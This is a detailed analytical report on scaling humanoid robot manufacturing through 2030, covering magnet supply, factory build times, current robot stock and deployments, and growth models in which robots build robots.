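Magnet makers can also get the same heat resistance with less dysprosium by using grain boundary diffusion, in which they coat a finished magnet with a heavy rare earth and heat it. The element spreads along the edges of the grains, where demagnetisation usually begins. Little of it enters their centres, where it would weaken the magnet without much benefit, so the loss of performance is small. The IEA lists the equipment for this process among the bottlenecks outside China.

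Samarium-cobalt magnets withstand heat better than NdFeB magnets, but they cost more and are weaker at normal temperatures. They are also subject to licensing under Announcement No. 18. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but a ferrite motor would produce roughly a third of the torque of an NdFeB motor of the same size for the same heat. Adamas Intelligence names iron-nitride magnets and induction motors as further options, though it expects the alternatives to increase demand for other materials such as copper. An induction motor heats its rotor when it holds a load still, which robot arms often have to do.

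Japan's experience suggests that users can cut rare-earth consumption considerably when they have to. China restricted exports in 2010, and some rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold. Japanese industry and government then worked together to reduce and replace rare earths, and the country's total demand fell 30% below its 2010 level.

### When material would run short

High prices alone would not stop robot makers from buying magnets. The IEA values a year's supply of the four magnet elements at about $6.4 billion, or roughly $66 a kilogram, so the 4 kg of magnets in one robot contain about $83 worth of these elements. Rare earths make up around 40% of a magnet's cost, according to SCI's *Critical minerals supply chain worries go from risk to reality*, so the robot's magnets would cost about $210. If rare-earth prices tripled, the robot would cost about $170 more, or 0.5% of the $35,000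 that Bank of America estimates for its parts.

There is plenty of magnet material to make up to about 100,000 humanoids a year, so at that scale only export licensing can cause a shortage. This may be why McKinsey and Bank of America's analysts disagree about the risk. Robot makers in China need no export licence for magnets they buy at home, so stricter licensing would move production towards China more than it would reduce the world total.

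Making a million humanoids a year would take up to 4,000 tonnes of magnets, which is less than 2% of world output but between a fifth and a third of output outside China. Western companies that wanted to avoid Chinese magnets entirely would have to compete with carmakers for magnets made elsewhere or wait for new plants. Using magnets without dysprosium and terbium would help these companies more than avoiding Chinese supply, because under current rules China could sell them such magnets without a licence.

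At ten million humanoids a year, the quantity of material would itself become a problem. The 40,000 tonnes needed would come on top of the roughly 95,000 tonnes of growth that the IEA's forecast implies for all other uses between 2024 and 2030. New mines outside China take about eight years to develop. If humanoid shipments kept doubling every six to eight months, they would rise from about 58,000 in 2026 to ten million in four to five years, before a mine begun today could open. Adamas Intelligence expects much slower growth, with demand for NdFeB from all kinds of robots rising by nearly 28% a year to 2040. At that rate, demand would take almost three years to double, which would give mines and magnet plants far longer to expand.

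## How fast factories could raise output

Makers are on course to ship about 58,000 humanoids in 2026. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. According to them, a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

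### From a finished design to volume production

A company with a working prototype still needs a building, production tools, approved suppliers, trained staff and a high yield, which is the share of units that pass inspection.

Tools make the largest difference to production speed. Engineers usually cut prototype parts one at a time on a computer-controlled machine. Figure's *BotQ* describes parts that used to take over a week to cut this way and now take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould. The moulds are expensive, so it makes sense to buy them only once the design has settled.

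Process qualification means proving that suppliers and production steps give the same result every time. Figure checked parts from hundreds of suppliers before approving them, and it inspects each robot at more than 50 points during assembly. The finished robot goes through over 80 functional tests and repeats squats, shoulder presses and jogging thousands of times to expose early failures.

Slightly more than 80% of Figure's robots passed the final tests on the first attempt, and the rest needed repairs. If assembly had 50 steps, each equally likely to cause a fault, each step would have to succeed 99.6% of the time for 80% of robots to pass, and 99.9% of the time for 95% to pass.

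Testing takes up capacity too. 曹 (2026) reports in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* that each finished robot at UBTECH's new plant in Liuzhou undergoes more than four hours of tests. At the plant's intended pace of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 robots would be in testing at any moment, plus any being retested after a failure.

A line's best hourly rate is a poor guide to its total output at this stage. When Figure announced that it had reached one robot an hour, it had delivered just over 350 of that model, or about 15 days' production at that rate around the clock. Figure said when it launched the model that it aimed to build 100,000 robots in four years, an average of 25,000 a year, which is twice the capacity of its first line.

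A shortage of money can also slow a company down, and more money goes into the robots than into the factory. Sankar (2026) found in *Agility Robotics* that Agility spent only $3.9 million on property and equipment in 2024, the year it fitted out its RoboFab plant in Oregon. The parts for its next 1,000 robots would cost about $150 million. Agility plans to rent out many of its robots, so it would pay for them up front and recover the money over several years.

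### Build times, floor space and staff

Denain and Rivière base their build times mainly on car factories, because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid more closely than most other factory work does.

| Project | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New plant in China, with urgent demand and ample money | 6–9 months | Tesla Shanghai, 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production |
| New plant in China, usual pace | 10–12 months | |
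| New plant in most Western countries | 2 years or more | |
| Refit of an American car plant | 6–10 months | Ford's plant in Louisville, 8–10 months |

The Shanghai example covers only the time to trial production. Reaching full rate can take much longer, as Tesla expects for its Optimus line in Fremont. Matching the fastest Chinese build times would also require unusual urgency, since Unitree has allowed two years to build its planned factory.

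To estimate how much factory space the industry would need, Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab. The plant has 70,000 square feet of floor, and Agility's goal is to build 10,000 robots a year there. They assume that it could really build 60% of that:

10,000 × 0.6 / 70,000 ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

At that density, producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

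The estimate rests on Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year, which the company has never come close to meeting. Its RoboFab plant builds 150 to 500 a year, or 0.002 to 0.007 per square foot, and at that density 10 million robots would need at least 1.4 billion square feet. That is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because the plant is short of orders rather than space. But its output does not support the figure of 0.09 either. In 2026 The Robot Report still described the plant as "designed to support" 10,000 robots a year. Agility expects to have only about 7,000 of its new robots in operation in 2030 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*), fewer than the plant would build in one year at the target rate.

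Two other comparisons give similar densities. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of just over 10,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That works out at 0.07 robots per square foot, which is also a planned figure. One daily shift would be enough to reach it, so adding a second would double the density to more than 0.13. Floor space is therefore a loose limit on output, because makers can run the same building for more hours a day.

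The staffing estimate is less convincing. Denain and Rivière assume 2,000 construction workers for each of the 20 factories, or 40,000 in all. They estimate that running the plants would take 40,000 to 120,000 people, because battery factories employ about as many people as it took to build them, and car factories two to three times as many. RoboFab's planned staff of 500 would build 6,000 robots a year, or 12 each. At that rate, 10 million robots would take more than 800,000 workers, about seven times the top of the range. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot, and Unitree's record supports this. The company built about 62 robots per employee in 2025, and at that rate 10 million robots would take about 160,000 workers. But most of Unitree's robots were quadrupeds, and contractors did part of the work.

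Hiring even 800,000 people is feasible for an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train workers while the factories are being built.

### How quickly production grew in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast manufacturers raised output after sudden jumps in demand. The table gives the manufacturers' yearly growth factors. The last column applies the faster rate for three years to an industry that starts at 200,000 robots a year.

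| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Robots a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 20 million |
| Small "first-person view" drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 460,000 |
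| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 980,000 |

Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and the United States still took four years to build the industry with massive government funding. The figure of 1.32 for drones looks too low, because makers of first-person view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, went from small workshops to more than 2 million a year. Denain and Rivière find that production of all drones doubled every 33 months, or grew by a factor of 1.29 a year, so the 1.32 may include ordinary consumer drones.

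They calculate how much growth accelerated in each case, rather than applying these growth rates to robots directly. The growth factor for US fighter production rose from 1.25 to 2.8, a 2.2-fold acceleration. In the cases they consider most comparable, growth accelerated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and they multiply the expected growth of robot production by those numbers.

For humanoids, they assume that output reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, a growth factor of 2.52 a year. Three years of accelerated growth would give

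200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 8.8 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

Denain and Rivière give a range of roughly 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. The upper figure requires output to grow 5.5-fold every year, faster than in any of the historical cases. Humanoid production was already growing quickly, and an industry near its limits may not be able to speed up by the same proportion as one that was barely growing.

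### The scenario for 2030

Denain and Rivière's final estimates are lower because new factories and reducers both take time. They expect makers to spend much of 2028 adding capacity, leaving about two years for fast growth. If output stayed at 200,000 in 2028 and then grew at the accelerated rates, it would reach 2.5 to 6.1 million by the end of 2030.

| Rate at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Doubling time needed from the end of 2027 |
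|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million a year | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million a year | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule | 6–8 months |
| Above 15 million a year | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands | Under 6 months |

These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would come off the lines during that calendar year.

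Output could reach the lowest range without growing any faster than it does now. If it kept doubling every nine months after 2027, it would reach 3.2 million a year. Market forecasters expect growth to slow well before then. Even IDC's raised forecast for 2030, more than 750,000 shipments, is half the bottom of Denain and Rivière's range. The first effect of a surge in demand would therefore be to keep the existing trend going.

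The scenario assumes that by the end of 2027 humanoids or mobile manipulators can do most manual work, and that buyers want almost unlimited numbers of them. It also assumes that money is no constraint and people run the factories and manage the expansion. Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent AI, and mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter after the first few waves of production. The humanoid they consider is a low- to mid-range model without very dexterous hands.

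### Output since April 2026

Denain and Rivière published their scenario on 22 April 2026, and shipments since then are consistent with its starting point. Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, a rate of 64,000 a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, makers need to double output about every ten months. Recently they have doubled it every six to eight months. Production is higher than shipments because Tesla keeps most of the robots it builds.

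Some Chinese figures are higher. China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026). PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of consumer robots that cost from 19,999 yuan ($3,000), said its total output rose from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in the 14 days to 8 November. That is about 360 a day, twice the rate at which all makers together shipped humanoids in the third quarter, by Counterpoint's count. This suggests that a company can raise output within weeks when the product is cheap and the production line is ready. It is much weaker evidence about full-size factory robots, which need stronger joints and longer tests.

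None of this shows how makers would respond to a surge, because the surge has not begun. Early in 2026, Counterpoint Research predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids installed in 2027, but manufacturing and warehousing took only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES reports that growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places.

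Factories already have spare capacity. UBTECH raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), but the Liuzhou plant alone could build twice that many in a year. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that mass production has outpaced proven demand, and that robots must now prove reliable and cheap enough to justify production at that scale.

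### Is war production a good guide?

Wartime governments could order car companies to make tanks, and they bought all the tanks those companies made. A robot maker has to obtain safety approvals and persuade customers, who may wait for a better model. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives the example of Waymo, which has self-driving technology that basically works but will still need years to build enough vehicles and win approval to replace most taxis. Even with urgent demand, American and European production of shells, which are far simpler than humanoids, grew by only 70% a year.

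Wartime comparisons could also understate how fast robot output could grow. Denain and Rivière point out that a robot that can replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would be worth far more than any product in the table. Companies could therefore raise more capital and pay more to remove each bottleneck. AI might also make people more productive. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, and argues that there is a lot to gain because some workers are far more productive than others. This could shorten factory design, training and fault-finding, though concrete would still need time to set and grinding machines would still take months to arrive.

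*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) gives a much faster estimate, suggesting that makers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting factories, especially car plants. The estimate compares the material in cars and robots by weight. A 1.5-tonne car weighs as much as about 20 robots of 70 kg, so the world's output of roughly 90 million vehicles a year weighs as much as almost 2 billion robots.

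An estimate based on floor space is much lower. At Denain and Rivière's densities, a robot takes up about as much factory space as a car, so converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year. The true figure is probably between the two estimates. Robots are smaller than cars, so a well-designed plant should fit more of them into the same space. But weight is a poor measure of the work involved, because assembly time depends mainly on the number of joints, wires and tests. Converted car plants would also lack most of the machines needed to make precision gears and screws for robots.

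The wartime growth rates are probably too high for the first year or two after a surge begins, since makers would still be building plants and qualifying suppliers. They could be too low later, once companies have settled on a few designs and can copy a working factory instead of developing a new one.

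## The working stock of robots at the end of 2026

About 70,000 humanoid robots will probably be in working order at the end of 2026. Most perform for audiences, record training data or serve as laboratory equipment. Perhaps 12,000 have gone to factories and warehouses, where they do roughly as much work as 2,400 full-time employees. For comparison, factories have more than 5 million industrial arms.

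### From shipments to stock

Makers shipped about 3,000 humanoids in 2024, 13,000 to 16,000 in 2025 by most counts, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint data reported by DIGITIMES. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's 16,000, the total for 2024 to 2026 will be 70,000 to 73,000.

Two other sources give similar totals for the early years. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, estimates that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world's output, which implies roughly 14,200 worldwide. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) cites the research firm Interact Analysis, which estimates that more than 20,000 robots were built in 2025 and fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Using those figures would raise the total by about 3,000.

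Some of these robots no longer work. Makers do not publish how many have broken down, so any estimate of retirements has to assume a lifetime. If robots fail at random, the share of a group that still works is

share = e^(−age / average life)

The table applies this to each group of shipments, with an average life of five years and of two.

| Shipped | Robots | Average age at end of 2026 | Working, five-year life | Working, two-year life |
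|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,000 | 30 months | 1,800 | 900 |
| 2025 | 16,000 | 17 months | 12,100 | 7,900 |
| January to June 2026 | 22,000 | 9 months | 18,900 | 15,100 |
| July to September 2026 | 16,000 | 4.5 months | 14,800 | 13,300 |
| October to December 2026 (assumed) | 16,000 | 1.5 months | 15,600 | 15,000 |
| Total | 73,000 | 9 months | 63,200 | 52,200 |

The assumed lifetime affects the estimate of the working stock much less now than it will in a few years, because the average robot is only nine months old.

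Shipment counts also leave out robots that makers keep. At 300 to 500 a week, Tesla would build about 7,000 to 11,000 Optimus robots from August through December. Counterpoint's third-quarter count probably excludes those built in August and September. If it included them, they would account for at least half of that quarter's rise over the average for the first half of the year, but DIGITIMES attributes the growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public venues. Figure had built 1,000 of its current model by July, and some of those may already be in the shipment counts.

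Adding 8,000 to 12,000 robots for the two companies gives a working stock of 60,000 to 75,000. The Tesla figure comes from a single news report, and many of those robots are test units. Unshipped robots could add a few thousand more, since Unitree seems to have built around 2,000 more humanoids than it had shipped by mid-2026.

Counts from Chinese industry bodies lead to a much higher total. For the first half of 2026, the Scene Application Alliance counts more than 30,000 shipments by Chinese makers, according to ChinaTechNews, and the Committee of 100 counts more than 40,000. If foreign makers shipped another 1,000 in that half, and full-year shipments are 2.45 times those of the first half, as in Counterpoint's data, the 2026 total would be 76,000 or 101,000. With Interact's figures for earlier years, a five-year life and 12,000 robots for Tesla and Figure, the stock would be roughly 97,000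 or 119,000. These are best treated as upper limits, because the Chinese totals may include small educational robots that other counters leave out.

### What the robots are for

Two research firms seem to disagree about what humanoids are used for. Counterpoint Research found that performances, data production and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global found that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier.

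Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), citing Unitree's prospectus, reports that universities and research institutions bought 70–74% of the company's humanoids in 2025.

| Source | What it covers | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Over 60% performance, data and research; 19% service and guidance; 13% manufacturing; 5% warehousing |
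| IDC, as Koetsier reports it | Shipments, January to June 2026 | 69% laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres |
| Smart Analytics Global, as TechRepublic reports it | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Over 70% industrial and commercial |
| Interact Analysis, as Wang reports it | Production, 2025 | About 10% real-world applications |
| Unitree, as Interesting Engineering reports it | Unitree's sales, 2025 | 70–74% universities and research; 9% industrial |

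The word "commercial" could explain most of the difference. A company that rents a dancing robot to a shopping centre is using it commercially, but Counterpoint would class the robot under performance. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehousing categories add up to 37%. To reach 70%, Smart Analytics Global would have to class just over half of the remaining robots as commercial, which is possible if it counts those in paid shows and company-run data centres.

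TechRepublic's summary suggests that the 70% figure for industrial and commercial use excludes performances, since it contrasts AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers with Unitree's research, education and performance customers. But the share could hardly reach 70% without performances. Unitree made 31% of the robots in Smart Analytics Global's total. If only 9% of Unitree's robots went to industry, as in 2025, about 97% of all other makers' robots would have to be in industrial or commercial use. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's small X2 is popular with companies that rent out robots for entertainment, and that Leju's robots work in data-production centres. GDN Online (2026) quotes Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, on the 70% figure, but she does not define the categories.

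Counterpoint's descriptions of demand have varied too. In January, it named logistics, manufacturing and the car industry among the main sources of demand in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). A month later, Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) put entertainment first with 26% of revenue, followed by data production with 22% and manufacturing with 17%. CGTN reports a similar order in IDC's shipment data for 2025, with entertainment first and warehousing last.

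Even robots in factories may do little production work. IDC describes their industrial use in 2025 as mostly demonstration lines and proof-of-concept tests. Wang reports that government subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships funded most of these projects. Interact does not expect large-scale commercial use until after 2032.

Applying Counterpoint's shares to the 54,000 robots expected to ship in 2026 gives about 7,000 for manufacturing, 2,700 for warehousing and 10,300 for service jobs such as guiding visitors or fetching medicines in unstaffed pharmacies. Interact's 10% share adds about 2,000 factory and warehouse robots from 2025. That makes around 12,000 humanoids sent to factories and warehouses, and nearly as many to shops and public places.

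### Measured work at BMW, Longcheer and Agility's customers

The best-known factory trial is BMW's test of Figure 02 at Spartanburg in 2025. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 mm, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. Over 11 months, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts for some 30,000 cars, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. BMW Group gives similar figures but puts the duration at 10 months.

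Figure's targets were to load three parts in 84 seconds, place them correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and need no human help during a shift. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) points out that Figure did not say how well the robots met these targets. Loading 90,000 parts three at a time takes 30,000 cycles, or about one every 150 seconds over 1,250 hours. This doesn't show that the robots were slow, because the total equals three parts for each of 30,000 cars, and the robots may have spent much of the time waiting for the next car.

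The trial was also small. Assembly Magazine reports that two robots took part. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about seven months of work for one person at 40 hours a week.

In June 2026, Figure's next model began a different job at Spartanburg. According to BMW Group (2026), it takes unsorted components from large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW also planned a summer pilot of AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, in battery assembly and component manufacturing at its Leipzig plant.

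The best documented Chinese case is a tablet factory in Nanchang owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, where AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots put tablets into testing machines and sort the good ones from the faulty. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or 285 an hour, without a mistake. AgiBot gives a maximum of 310 tablets an hour and says each operation takes 19 to 20 seconds. At that speed, one robot handling one tablet at a time could process only about 185 an hour, so the figure of 310 must cover several robots or several tablets per operation.

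Eight of the robots then worked around the clock on a livestream from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That could have been up to 1,150 robot-hours, almost as many as in the whole BMW trial. The city government reports a 100% success rate, but only for telling good tablets from faulty ones. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* describes a communication failure that left two tablets stacked together, and a worker had to step in. The success rate fell briefly to about 99.96%, and the robot resumed work after two minutes.

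Small differences in the success rate matter on a production line. AgiBot says the robots handle about 3,000 tablets per shift. They would make about one mistake per shift at a success rate of 99.96%, but 30 at 99%, the minimum AgiBot gives on its website. A version of the same announcement that the news agency AAP carried in April gives 99.9%, which would mean three.

AgiBot's reported running times are also inconsistent. The April announcement claims more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, but AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026), another company release, claims more than 64 hours in July. A cumulative total cannot fall, so either the two figures cover different things or one is wrong. The company planned to have 100 robots on production lines by the third quarter, but it is unclear whether it did.

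Agility's Digit has the longest record in logistics. Interesting Engineering, citing company filings and an outside tracker, reports that Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Between 40 and 150 of them are in service. The best estimate is 75, which gives an average of about 870 hours per robot.

| Deployment | Robots | Running time | Work done | Reported failures |
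|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | 2 | Over 1,250 hours in total | Over 90,000 parts loaded | "Minimal" hardware failures, no number |
| AgiBot G2 at Longcheer, reported April 2026 | Unclear | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks | None |
| AgiBot G2 at Longcheer, 23–28 June 2026 | 8 | Up to six days, day and night | Tablets loaded, unloaded and moved | At least one that needed a worker |
| Agility Digit, all customers | About 75 | Over 65,000 hours in total | Mostly crates moved | Undisclosed |

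None of these companies reports the average time between failures or the share of work the robots did without remote help, so a buyer cannot tell how many technicians a fleet would need.

Workers are also still faster than the robots. UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only in some tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). Tam said manufacturers were ordering the robots anyway to avoid falling behind competitors.

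### How long humanoids last

Nobody has yet shown that a humanoid can work in a factory for several years. A robot working two shifts a day, or about 4,000 hours a year, would have to last 20,000 hours to reach the five-year life that many forecasts assume. Digit's average of 870 hours is about 4% of that. Joint gears may be one limit, since Laifual claims a life of 10,000 hours for its strain-wave reducers, and a robot that used them constantly would need at least one replacement set to reach 20,000.

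In Figure's trial at BMW, the forearm failed most often. It fits three joints into a narrow space that is hard to cool, and its cables bend whenever the wrist moves. For the next model, Figure removed the moving cables and a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist. The finding was useful, but it also shows that a weakness can take hundreds of hours of real work to appear.

New models may replace many humanoids before they wear out. Figure retired its entire Figure 02 fleet after launching Figure 03, including the robots used at BMW, even though it had reported few hardware failures. If other makers do the same, the two-year column in the stock table could be more accurate than the five-year one.

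### Other kinds of robot

Humanoids are a very small part of the world's robot stock. The International Federation of Robotics put the number of industrial robots in use at about 5 million in 2025. Another year of 9% growth would bring it to almost 5.5 million by the end of 2026, or nearly 80 for every humanoid.

For most other types, only sales or output figures are available, so the table gives rough stocks estimated from those figures. The estimates assume a lifetime for the robots and, except for logistics robots, continued growth at the rates that Denain and Rivière calculate for 2022 to 2025.

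| Type | Output or sales in 2025 | Assumed life | Rough stock at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 13,000–16,000 | 2–5 years | 60,000–75,000 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 5 years | 320,000 |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 | 5 years | 590,000 |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 12 years | 5.5 million, from the federation's count |
| Drones | 16 million | 3 years | 49 million |
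| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 5 years | 140 million |

The logistics figure assumes that sales stayed at the 2025 level for five years. It could be far too low, because companies such as Amazon build many of their own warehouse robots, which a survey of suppliers may miss. The estimate for quadrupeds is also uncertain, since their output was doubling every ten months.

The table omits mobile manipulators because there is no reliable worldwide count of them. IDC's revenue figures for 2025 suggest that they and other AI-controlled industrial robots, such as collaborative arms, may do more useful work than humanoids. These robots brought in about 3.6 billion yuan, compared with 2.1 billion for humanoids and similar new designs. Customers used them for loading machines, inspecting and polishing parts, and assembly, which humanoid makers also want their robots to do.

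### How many workers the humanoids could replace

The amount of human work that a robot fleet does each year can be estimated as

full-time workers = robots at work × (hours per robot / 2,000) × output per hour relative to a person

with 2,000 hours as one person's working year. The table gives four cases.

| Case | Robots at work | Hours a year each | Output relative to a person | Full-time workers |
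|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: half of the factory and warehouse robots work | 6,000 | 700 | 30% | 630 |
| Middle: all factory and warehouse robots work | 12,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 2,400 |
| High: service robots work too, for two shifts | 22,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 22,000 |
| Limit: the whole stock works almost continuously | 70,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 105,000 |

The middle case is probably closest to the truth. Its 1,000 hours a year is in line with the short records at BMW and Agility's customers, and its 40% is the midpoint of UBTECH's range. The result is less than 2% of BMW's workforce of about 154,500. The limit is unrealistic with today's robots because many are the size of a child and have no usable hands.

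These figures exclude the people who look after the robots. In the middle case, if each technician or remote operator watched 20 robots, the work would require 600 people and the net saving would fall to 1,800 workers. Robots that record training data can increase the demand for labour, because a person often guides each movement.

The existing robots could do more work if more of them were in use, for longer hours and at higher speeds. If all 12,000 robots in the middle case ran for 4,000 hours a year at human speed, they would do the work of 24,000 people, ten times the figure in the table. Better software and more reliable joints could therefore add as much useful labour over the next year or two as several doublings of production.

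### Robots in robot factories

Robots already help make other robots, but most of the robots doing this work are industrial arms. Denain and Rivière mention this only briefly and do not estimate how much of the work arms do. Other automatic machines, such as gear cutters, thread grinders and moulding presses, make many of the parts. People load and maintain much of this equipment.

Final assembly of humanoids still relies heavily on people. A photograph with Chan's article shows workers assembling a robot at LY iTech's "Super Factory" in Beijing in May 2026. Unitree owns so little machinery that its workers must do most of the assembly by hand. Joining limbs to a torso and threading cables through joints are difficult for today's robots, partly because cables bend unpredictably and designs change often. People also find faults, repair robots that fail their tests and set up the line for each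 new model.

Humanoids play a much smaller part so far. Tesla, the parts maker Schaeffler and Apptronik's manufacturer Jabil all use humanoids or plan to, but it is unclear whether any of these robots regularly help build other humanoids. The tablet testing at Longcheer is perhaps the closest match to a job in a robot factory, since robot factories also have to move motors and circuit boards in and out of testing machines.

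Robot makers would save little by automating only their own assembly lines. Direct labour is only about 8% of Unitree's cost of making a humanoid. Most of the cost is materials, and their price includes the wages of people at other companies who mine ore, refine metals, grind gears and wind motors. Making robots with almost no human labour would require automating most of those jobs too.

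## How robot numbers would grow if robots built robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots, and their number doubled every year, today's roughly 70,000 humanoids would become 10 million in about seven years and a billion in about fourteen. Robots cannot yet do all of that work. The calculation assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and that the robots also build the factories, machine tools and power plants they need. Published estimates of the doubling time under these conditions range from a few months to a few years, with about one year in the middle.

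### Growth from the existing stock

If a stock N₀ doubles every T years, the time it needs to reach a target is

delay = T × log₂(target / N₀)

From 70,000, ten million is 7.2 doublings away and a billion is 13.8.

| Doubling time | Time to 10 million | Time to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | 7.2 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 years | 14.3 years | 27.6 years |

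Starting with ten times as many robots would mean 3.3 fewer doublings to reach a given total. The dispute over how many humanoids exist makes a much smaller difference. Counts from Chinese industry bodies imply a stock of up to 119,000, and starting there instead of at 70,000 would save about nine months if the stock doubled every year.

The doubling time has a far larger effect than the starting stock. Cutting it from a year to six months would bring the billionth robot forward by 6.9 years. The starting stock would have to be 8.4 million robots, or 120 times today's, to save as much time.

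T also depends on how long robots last. Suppose robots build new ones fast enough to double the stock in a year if none broke, a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69 a year. If the average robot lasts five years, breakdowns reduce that rate by 0.2, and the stock takes 1.4 years to double. If it lasts two years, they reduce the rate by 0.5, and doubling takes 3.6 years.

### Adding ordinary factories

Factories run by people would keep making robots too. If they add F robots a year, the stock grows at

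dN/dt = F + (ln 2 / T) × N

In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year, by Counterpoint's count. With F at that level and T at one year, robots build more than the ordinary factories do once

N > F × T / ln 2 = 64,000 / 0.693 ≈ 92,000

Starting from 70,000, the stock would pass that point in just over two months. For constant F, the full solution is

N(t) = (N₀ + C) × 2^(t/T) − C, where C = F × T / ln 2

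The ordinary factories therefore have almost the same effect as an extra 92,000 robots at the start. With them, the stock reaches 10 million in 6.0 years instead of 7.2. With the factories but no robots at the start, it would take 6.8 years, so the existing stock shortens the time by only about ten months. The case with no starting stock may be more realistic, because few of today's humanoids could do factory work.

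The crossover point rises in proportion to F. If F is 200,000 robots a year, the output Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, the crossover is at about 290,000 robots. If F is 1.5 to 3 million a year, which they consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030, the crossover is at 2.2 to 4.3 million.

If F keeps growing, the robots' output takes longer to overtake it, or never does. Suppose ordinary factories' output starts at 64,000 a year and doubles every eight months. The robots' output then overtakes it after seven or eight months, when there are about 177,000 robots. If ordinary output doubles every six months, the robots' output gets ever closer to it but never passes it. Recent growth has been between these two rates. In practice the two terms would also be hard to separate, since robots would probably take over some jobs in ordinary factories long before they could run a whole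 one.

### How soon a robot could pay for another

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, estimate T from wages and prices. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does the work of three people, and they assume it is also twice as productive as the average worker, so it does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for another robot in

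100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

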